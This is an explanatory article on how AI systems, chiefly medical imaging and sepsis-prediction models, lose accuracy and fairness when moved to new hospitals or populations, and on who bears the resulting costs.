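# Who Bears the Cost When AI Systems Fail Outside Their Training Distribution

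## What an out-of-distribution failure is and who can end up paying for it

An AI system that learns from examples works best on cases that resemble those examples. An out-of-distribution failure is an error the system makes because a kind of case was absent from its training data, or rare in them. For example, in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three image models to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients, only two of whom had less than 5 millilitres of tumour in total. They tested the models on scans of 118 other patients from seven hospitals and research institutions. Thirty-seven of these patients had less than 5 millilitres of tumour, and the models failed on 61% to 76% of them. The better models still outlined large tumours fairly well.

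The scans came from archives, so the result didn't affect anyone's treatment, but in a working clinic it might have. A patient could go home with an undetected tumour. Or a radiologist could catch the miss and outline the tumour by hand, and the hospital would pay for that work on top of the software. The company that sold the software may lose nothing. How often patients and hospitals bear the loss, and what might shift it to the company, depends partly on statistics and partly on contracts, liability law and insurance.

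Newer kinds of model still have this problem. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, review systems ranging from simple predictors to agents that carry out several steps, and list weaker performance in new populations and institutions among the familiar obstacles.

The *training distribution* is the mix of people, places, equipment and conditions represented in the data a system was trained on. The *deployment population* is everyone whose data the system processes or whom its outputs affect, including people who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian in front of an automated car. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the data the system processes in use. Some shift is nearly always present, and much of it is harmless.

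### Three ways the data can change

Write *x* for what the system receives (a scan, a recording, a list of symptoms) and *y* for the right answer. The training data are draws from a joint distribution of the two, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The basic shifts differ in which factor moves.

In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, p(y | x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The night images are darker, but a dog in them should still be labeled a dog.

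In a **label shift**, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes while the distribution of features for each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. Influenza causes the same fever and cough in July as in January but is far less common, so a model trained on winter patients to diagnose influenza from a cough will diagnose it too often in summer.

In a **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x), changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. A translation system that learned one region's usage can get another's wrong even when every word appeared in its training data.

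Anyone with recent inputs can look for a covariate shift in them, but a concept shift may not change the inputs at all. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so no method that uses only the pictures could detect the change. New cases with correct labels would reveal it, but somebody has to pay an expert to label them.

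Real moves from one hospital to another tend to mix all three. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network detected 42% of the NIH images labelled with oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, but only 0.8% of those at Stanford, or one image of 121. The inputs differed, as far more of the Stanford images with a recorded view were taken with the beam passing front to back. Oedema was also more frequent at Stanford, appearing in about 17% of images against 2% at NIH. The labels had different origins too, since panels of radiologists agreed on the Stanford labels, while the NIH labels were text-mined from written reports.

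Frequency alone cannot explain that collapse. In a pure label shift, only the frequency of the disease changes. Sick patients' images look the same as before, so a fixed cut-off catches the same share of them. The network could still rank the Stanford images tolerably well. Given one image with oedema and one without, it would score the first higher about 83% of the time. The problem was the cut-off, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data and which a hospital with a labelled local sample could reset. A shift is a reason to test a network, but it does not prove that the network will fail. Averaged over ten findings, the same network ranked images from Hanoi better than those from the NIH, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

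The same three changes can also occur between groups of people within a single dataset. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example of each. Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the images differ. Unequal access to care makes a disease more common in one racial group's records than in another's. A language model that extracts diagnoses from written reports is less accurate in some languages, so the labels differ in quality. Jones and Glocker then treat every fairness problem as a shift from the biased data one has to the unbiased data one would want. This simplification is useful, but they acknowledge that someone must first decide which differences between groups are unfair, and that this cannot be determined from the data.

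### Absent, rare, or merely difficult

An AI system can fail people who were missing from its training data, people who were in it in small numbers, and people who were well represented in it. These cases are worth distinguishing because the remedies differ and, arguably, so does the blame.

*Environment and DistributionShift* has a good example of a group missing from the training data. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could then tell the sick from the healthy almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise as easily as by the disease. The data included no healthy older men, whom the test would need to identify as healthy. The company wasted a significant sum, and it bore that loss itself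 because the flaw came out during development.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, formally separates absent groups from rare ones. In *domain generalization*, the test domains (hospitals, say) do not overlap with the training domains at all. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain appeared in training but in different proportions. The standard correction for rare groups is to weight each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. In the liver study, patients with very little tumour made up 1.9% of the training cases and 31.4% of the larger outside group, so each would have to count about sixteen times. For an absent group, the training probability is zero, so no weight can be calculated and only new data can help. Even for rare groups, weighting works somewhat less well than the arithmetic suggests,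 because counting two patients sixteen times adds no data from new patients.

Whether someone is absent from the training data or only rare in it also depends on which characteristic is considered. All 103 training patients in the liver study had undergone a treatment that can leave dense oil in the tumour, while most of the outside tumours were untreated. Patients like those in the outside group were therefore rare in the training data if classified by tumour size, but mostly absent if classified by treatment. Kutlu and colleagues emphasised size, which was the only measured property still associated with accuracy after they adjusted for the others.

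Some failures are ordinary errors, which occur even on data like the training data. The chest X-ray network that nearly stopped finding oedema at Stanford had already missed 58% of it at NIH, on held-out images from the hospital that supplied its training data. Nearly two-thirds of all the findings it flagged at NIH were wrong, though noisy labels inflate that figure. Small liver tumours are also hard to detect. Kutlu and colleagues report that systems trained on the larger outside collection had found 46% to 55% of its individual tumours, against about 20% for the transferred model. If these figures are comparable (the scoring rules may not match exactly), even a model trained on patients from that collection would have missed roughly half the tumours, and the shift accounts for a further 26 to 35 in every hundred.

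*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes MIT researchers who took a similar precaution. When they looked for patients at a second hospital on whom the best models from a first hospital did worst, they separated out the cases that were simply difficult to classify. Some of the best models were the worst for up to 75% of the second hospital's patients, while the overall average still looked good.

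This distinction matters in deciding who should pay. If someone complains about an ordinary error, the developer can fairly reply that every test misses something and that the buyer knew the published accuracy. That reply is weaker when the error comes from a gap in the data, because the developer was best placed to see the gap.

### When the training data are secret

This sorting requires access to the training data. Kutlu and colleagues could count the small tumours because their datasets are public, but most commercial systems offer nothing comparable. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, checked that its test images lay outside the models' training data. It had to limit this check to models with disclosed training data, which excluded those built on in-house collections.

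Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products, often disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these developers. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data were among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, found full documentation of data curation for only 7 of 39 models. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these models are trained in several stages on different data. This makes "out of distribution" harder to define, because an input can fall outside the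 data used in one stage but within the data used in another.

Medical devices are more tightly regulated, but public information about them is also limited. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of these summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information and more than half gave no sample size. In Japan, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, none of 20 approved products came with complete demographics for its stand-alone performance test. Outsiders often cannot tell who a device was tested on, let alone who it was trained on.

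Outsiders can usually observe only a difference in error rates between two hospitals or two groups of people. This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show whether the people who fared worse were absent from the training data, rare in it, badly labelled or just harder cases. One can call a failure out-of-distribution as a matter of fact only if the data are public or the developer has described them in enough detail. Otherwise the term is an inference, and honest writers say so and name their evidence. The best evidence is generally an external validation, which tests the system on data from a site or population that played no part in building it.

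### The parties and the bill

The *developer*, called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, builds the system and puts it on the market. The *deployer*, such as a hospital, police force or utility, uses it on others. The *affected person* suffers the consequences of an output, whether or not they are anybody's customer. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which OpenAI is the developer, an insurance company is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. The user and the affected person are often different people, as when a radiologist uses the liver software and the patient bears the consequences. One organisation can also hold two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

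The affected person is the first to be harmed. They can be injured, lose time to a second scan or another day off work, or be left with a wrong record or decision, such as a false finding that stays in their medical file or a refused benefit.

The deployer's costs begin with extra staff work. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, includes a model whose specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients. It caught as many true cases as before, but false alarms rose from 60 to 300 for every 1,000 such patients, and a person has to check each one. Local testing adds to the deployer's costs. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a hospital should re-tune the cut-offs on its own labelled sample before use. They also found that a cheaper safeguard, a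 heat map of the image areas that most influenced a model's output, added almost nothing to the model's confidence score as a warning of error.

Repair and compensation are the costs most likely to reach the developer. Repair means collecting the missing data, retraining the system and sending out an update. Contracts and liability law determine who owes compensation. Users can also lose the service itself. If a hospital switches off the liver software after too many misses, patients with large tumours lose it too, even though it worked for them.

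Reducing the harm to patients can raise the hospital's costs. When Kutlu and colleagues withheld the 30% of outside cases in which their convolutional model was least confident, complete failures among the remaining cases fell from 28.8% to 7.2%. That would spare some patients an injury, but it would also send 35 of 118 scans back to radiologists, two-thirds of them from patients with very little tumour. The hospital would then pay for both the software and much of the work it had bought the software to avoid.

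Public statistics record these losses very unevenly. Injuries and repairs are the most likely to appear, because the FDA keeps databases of adverse events and recalls. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events there, for 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Forty devices had been recalled. The lack of adverse event reports for the other 655 devices doesn't show that they caused no harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical triage tool that works badly, so doctors ignore it. Nobody has a reason to file a report, so the regulator never learns of the problem. Studies before release don't fill this gap, because so few of them track patient outcomes (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

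Outside medicine, the main source is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that held more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. It depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents attention-grabbing events and misses harms that do not occur as separate events. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts the same incidents into 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury, property damage and financial loss, but also rates them one at a time. Lost time, extra staff work and local testing seldom count as incidents, so neither source would include ten extra minutes of checking on every shift.

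## How a change of population produces unequal errors

The error rate that a developer reports is usually an average over everyone in a test. Each group of people counts in proportion to its size, so the figure depends on who took part as well as on how well the system works for them. If group *g* makes up a share s_g of the population and has a group error rate e_g, the overall error rate is

E = Σ s_g · e_g

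When the system moves to a population with new shares s′ and new error rates e′, the rise splits into two parts:

E′ − E = Σ (s′_g − s_g) · e_g + Σ s′_g · (e′_g − e_g)

The first sum is the effect of a change in the mix of groups, and the second is the effect of the system working better or worse within each group.

Suppose a developer tests a system at a hospital where group A makes up 90% of the patients and group B 10%. The system gets 5% of A's cases wrong and 15% of B's, so the overall error rate is 4.5% + 1.5% = 6%, and B suffers a quarter of all the errors. A second hospital treats the two groups in equal numbers. Even if each group's error rate stays the same, the overall rate there is 10%. If B's error rate also rises to 25%, perhaps because B's patients arrive there at a later stage of the disease, the overall rate reaches 15% and B suffers 83% of the errors. Four points of the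 nine-point rise come from the change in patient mix and five from the increase in B's error rate.

This split matters in a dispute over who should pay, but it can't settle the dispute because another split is equally valid. One could measure B's decline at the first hospital's mix, where B is only a tenth of the patients. The decline then accounts for one point of the rise and the change of mix for eight. A developer would prefer this split because it attributes most of the rise to the hospital's patients. The hospital could answer that its mix raised the average only because the system was already three times as likely to fail B. If both groups had started with the same error rate, a change of mix alone could not have moved the average.

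Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove the same point for other rates in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. If a model gives a positive answer to 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall share of positive answers falls linearly from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population. The total fall equals the gap between the two groups' rates.

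Banks have a similar problem when a credit-scoring model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes testing first for a change in the composition of the borrowers, then for a covariate shift, and counting only the decline that neither explains as degradation of the model itself. As the hospital example suggests, the order of the tests can affect how much of the decline is attributed to the model.

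### What an alarm means when a disease is rarer

A group's error rate is an average of the rate of missed cases among the sick and the rate of false alarms among the healthy, weighted by how common the disease is (its prevalence). A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so about 47% of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 who are sick and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

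The overall error rate doesn't reflect this change. It falls slightly, from 11% to 10.2%, because there are fewer sick people to miss. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would think the test had improved, while the staff would find that six in seven alarms were false. The same thing can happen between two groups in one hospital. If the disease is common in one group and rare in the other, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity in both can still lead to many more unnecessary scans per case found in the second group.

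The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when the test is used on a new population, but in practice they may not. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations, but specificity could fall much further, dropping 24 percentage points among the older trauma patients. In the example, a drop that large combined with the lower prevalence would leave fewer than one in twenty alarms correct.

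### Why equal accuracy may not survive a move

Two groups with equal error rates at one hospital will have equal rates at the next only if both rates change by the same amount. Ordinary training does not ensure this. At the new hospital, the groups may differ in age, severity of illness or the equipment used to examine them, and the model may have relied on a pattern that, for one of the groups, held only at the old hospital.

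*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes one way a change of population can produce unequal errors. Ordinary training tends to match a model's average score in each group to how common the disease was in that group's training data. Kina and Petersen trained a network to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays where three-quarters of the patients with a collapse had a chest drain (the tube that treats it) and three-quarters of the others had none. When they tested it on patients who broke this pattern, it scored a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain above one with a drain and no collapse only 23% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test set held just 100 images and the researchers created the imbalance on purpose, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The errors are worrying because a patient with a collapsed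 lung and no drain has probably not been treated yet. Newer pretrained image models learned the same shortcut.

Two earlier studies tested whether fair models stay fair when used on a different real-world population. The larger is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023 as *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. The researchers trained 3,456 convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four tasks (detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or nothing wrong), four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together) and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starts for each combination. For each network, the researchers measured how much the groups differed in how often ill patients were wrongly cleared,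 the error most likely to delay treatment.

In Boston, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and patients under 40 in detecting an enlarged heart, and several of the methods designed to reduce such gaps closed it with little loss of overall performance. The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi. Networks that performed well overall in Boston generally performed well elsewhere too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston closely predicted the gap elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping had a negative correlation, and three more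 had only a weak positive one.

In the other eight combinations, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. Testing at the original site therefore has some value, but a buyer can't know in advance whether the result will hold for their own patients. The results on race also cover fewer places than the list of cities suggests, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race.

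One of their examples ran in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a network that looked for X-rays with nothing wrong mistakenly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Gaps don't always widen after a shift. Severe noise can shrink them in speech recognition, though a gap that narrows because everyone's errors have risen is not much of a gain. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model its developer found fair in testing may not be fair in a new setting. They also pointed out that the FDA relied on the developer's own assessment and did not require external validation.

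Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, investigated why such moves fail. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs on 12,024 cases from two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The model's accuracy differed between age groups by at most about 1 point on other US cases, but by almost 13 points on the Colombian cases.

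To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram in which age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all of these affect the photographs. For each item in the diagram, they reweighted the two datasets to match the factors that influence it, then checked whether the item still differed. Every item did. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the photographs differed even after further adjustment for condition. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift, whereas most remedies assume that only one of these things has changed.

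Their second example compared units within one Boston medical centre. The researchers trained a model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, using 80% of the 17,641 patients from the centre's general intensive care units and keeping the rest for tuning and testing. They then tested it on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the pattern differed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac ones. The researchers then adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates across ages in the general units, which reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A cardiac unit that adopted the adjusted model because of the 0.8-point gap would have ended up with a less equal system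 than the original.

### Which fairness measures hold when prevalence changes

One kind of shift provably preserves some equality between groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease whose prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups. They assume that within each group, sick people still look like the sick people in the training data and healthy people like the healthy ones. They compare three common definitions of fairness.

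| Measure | What must be equal across groups | When prevalence changes by group |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and the rate of false alarms among the healthy | Holds |
| Demographic parity | The share of people the system flags | Drifts |
| Predictive parity | The share of alarms that are correct | Drifts, sometimes sharply |

Equalised odds holds because it uses only rates within the sick and within the healthy, which a pure label shift within each group leaves unchanged. The other two measures combine the sick and the healthy, so they depend on how many there are of each. With π for prevalence, the share of a group that the system flags is

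π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)

In the earlier example, the share of people flagged falls from 17% to 11.4% as prevalence drops from 10% to 2%. The share of alarms that are correct falls much further, from 47% to 14%, because the number of correct alarms falls in proportion to prevalence while the total number of alarms falls less. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier better than chance cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change unless the changes in different groups offset one another exactly.

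The paper's simulations matched its theory. The gap in equalised odds stayed at about 0.03 however much prevalence changed, while the gap in the share flagged grew from almost nothing to over 0.2. The paper also proposes a correction for demographic parity that estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled data and resets each group's cut-off. In one test, the correction reduced the gap in the share flagged from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2%, but it raised the gap in equalised odds from 0.029 to about 0.15. A hospital therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants, and that choice affects which patients bear the remaining errors.

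Equalised odds also does not guarantee equal overall error rates. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in every group has an overall error rate of 11% in a group with 10% prevalence and 15% in a group with 50% prevalence.

The theorem assumes that sick people look the same as sick people did before, and healthy people the same as healthy people did, and the Colombian photographs failed that condition. Asiaee and Aryan used synthetic data and real datasets resampled to satisfy it, so their experiments can't show how often real shifts do. The theorem is perhaps more useful for ruling out an explanation. If a system had equalised odds at the developer's site and has clearly lost them at a hospital using the same cut-offs, the local disease rate alone cannot be the reason. Something about the patients, the images or the labels must have changed too.

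Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from standard datasets. The measured gaps between groups varied widely, even when the model stayed the same. Some apparent losses of fairness are therefore only noise, and confirming a real decline in a small group takes many cases. Ehyaei and colleagues propose certifying the largest gap that could occur in any population within a set distance of the test data. But their method holds the proportions of each group and outcome fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover changes in the mix of groups or the prevalence of outcomes.

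### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. With group A at 90% and group B at 10%, it would accept almost nine extra points of error for B in return for one point less for A. The best-known alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which looks for the model *f* that does best under the least favourable mix of groups:

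min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g · L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the model's average loss (its penalty for errors) on group *g*, and λ is any possible set of group shares. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this to patients grouped by the medical tests they have had, since the mix in the records reflects only which tests doctors happened to order. The least favourable mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so preparing for every possible mix means reducing that group's loss.

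When the mix does change, the gain can be large. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on US income data with a shifted mix of education levels. Accuracy for the worst-off group was only 8% with ordinary training, compared with 56% with group DRO and 61% with the paper's extension of group DRO.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) found the same weakness in TabPFN, a recent general-purpose model for tables of data. In a simulation where two majority groups supplied 90% of the training examples, the model's accuracy averaged 66% across all four groups but was only 31% for the worst. TabPFN makes each prediction by comparing a new case with labelled examples, giving some more weight than others. Examples from the same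 group received 97% of the weight for a typical majority case but only 23% for a typical minority case, so predictions for minority cases relied mostly on the majority's examples. Retraining 0.016% of the model's parameters with Group DRO raised the minority figure to 56% and improved accuracy for the worst-off group.

The method requires someone to decide which groups matter before training begins, and every training example needs a group label. Each group must also be present in the data, because a group with no examples has no loss to minimise. Hospitals often lack the labels. Kim and colleagues avoided the need for them by clustering similar cases and treating the clusters as groups. On five standard datasets, their method did better for the worst-off group, on average, than other methods that use no true group labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) does much the same for medical images with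 missing patient records. But a cluster may not match any group that a patient or a court would recognise. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) adds that researchers often evaluate such methods as if they knew all the relevant groups in the validation data. A developer entering a new market doesn't have that knowledge.

Group DRO also protects only against a change of mix, the first sum in the decomposition. It assumes that the cases within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested robust training methods on a standard set of bird photographs after changing the species within the minority group. Most of the methods became notably less accurate for the worst-off group. One had slightly outscored the paper's own method on the original data, but its score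 fell by about 35% after the change.

This may help explain the chest X-ray results, since Group DRO was one of the methods that closed gaps in Boston. Outside Boston, a different approach produced the smallest gaps on average. It trains a network so that its internal representation of an image contains as little information as possible about the patient's demographic group. Yang and colleagues suggested that removing this information might be the key to keeping a model fair in a new setting.

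More recent work casts doubt on that idea. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that remove group information from a model's representation have fundamental limits when the test data resemble the training data. It also argues that their validity under a shift depends on how the data are biased. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing the information completely can create new gaps between groups. If the representation contains no information about group membership, the system must flag the same share of every group. When a disease really is more common in one of two groups, their error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, and one group may bear all of that error.

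When Parikh and colleagues tested removal on Dutch census data, the gap in equalised odds widened from 0.05 to 0.31, and the chance that the model ranked a positive case above a negative one fell from 90% to 71%. A more limited version, which removes group differences only among people with the same outcome, kept the gap at 0.03 with almost no loss of performance, though it widened the gap on US crime data. Parikh and colleagues think earlier studies saw benefits because the methods in those studies mostly failed to remove the information. If they are right, the results from Boston could still hold in practice, but their explanation would be wrong, and a developer who removed the information more thoroughly could get worse results.

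Another option is to correct the network's scores without changing the network itself. Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores of patients with and without drains as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The network's success at ranking patients who broke the pattern rose from 23% to 73%. For patients who fitted it, success fell from over 99% to the same 73%, because the drain no longer helped the ranking. This correction requires the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the network. That is easy for a chest drain, but the law may restrict it for race or religion.

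Few of these remedies have been tested in routine care. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on a single collection of X-rays, without a change of hospital, and found no significant difference among them in how much performance varied between groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of systems that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 11 had checked performance by the mother's characteristics, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 had tested a remedy on new patients as they arrived.

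## Medical systems that lose accuracy in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Earlier treatment improves the odds of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sells a tool to help detect it, called the Epic Sepsis Model. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from the hospital's records and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it, and independent researchers have since tested it and its successor on very different groups of patients.

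### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). Their main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

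The AUC covers every possible cut-off, but a hospital has to choose one. At a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, missing the other 1,709. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The most important alerts were the 183 for patients whose doctors had not started antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

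*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that the cut-off was too low for doctors and nurses, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that those 183 patients were the ones it was meant to catch. The last point is fair. The first does not help Epic much, because a higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed, and changing the cut-off does not change the AUC.

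Epic's stronger objection, made in correspondence described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, was that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he did not consider its definition the useful one.

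The definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2's scores for 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions and found an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The paper also cites an outside evaluation of version 1 that identified sepsis from billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some of the drop at Michigan was therefore probably due to a different definition of sepsis rather than a failure on new patients.

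Timing was a more serious problem for Epic. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan team's study of the scores of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team used scores from the whole hospital stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions, since its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics. This is the same kind of shortcut as using a chest drain to identify a collapsed lung. But this flaw would have made the model a poor early warning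 at the three original health systems too, so it is better described as a design fault than as an out-of-distribution failure.

### Sicker hospitals and a county emergency service

A study of the same model at nine hospitals in one network, covering more than 800,000 encounters, provides better evidence of a population effect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the AUC for each hospital. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

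The pattern comes largely from two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate and the AUC were only weakly related. A higher sepsis rate would not by itself lower the AUC, but the researchers suggested that in a hospital full of very sick people, patients without sepsis look much more like patients with it.

These patients may be hard cases rather than cases missing from the training data. Dutta and colleagues found a similar gradient with a model trained and tested within a single health system. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If local training doesn't remove the gradient, a gap in the original training data is unlikely to be the whole cause.

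*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model in the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston, where about 55% of encounters were with Hispanic patients and 30% with Black patients. Over 145,885 encounters in 2023, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within the next six hours, and 7.6% of alerts were correct on that measure. Measured over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity was about 42%, but in half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis began.

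Ostermayer and colleagues thought that racial differences between their patients and those in Epic's data had most likely contributed to these results. They may be right, but they did not report the alert's accuracy by race, only how often each group developed sepsis, and those rates did not differ significantly. The patients were also poorer than average and had come to an emergency department, and the study used yet another definition of sepsis, so it can't separate the effects of these differences from any effect of race.

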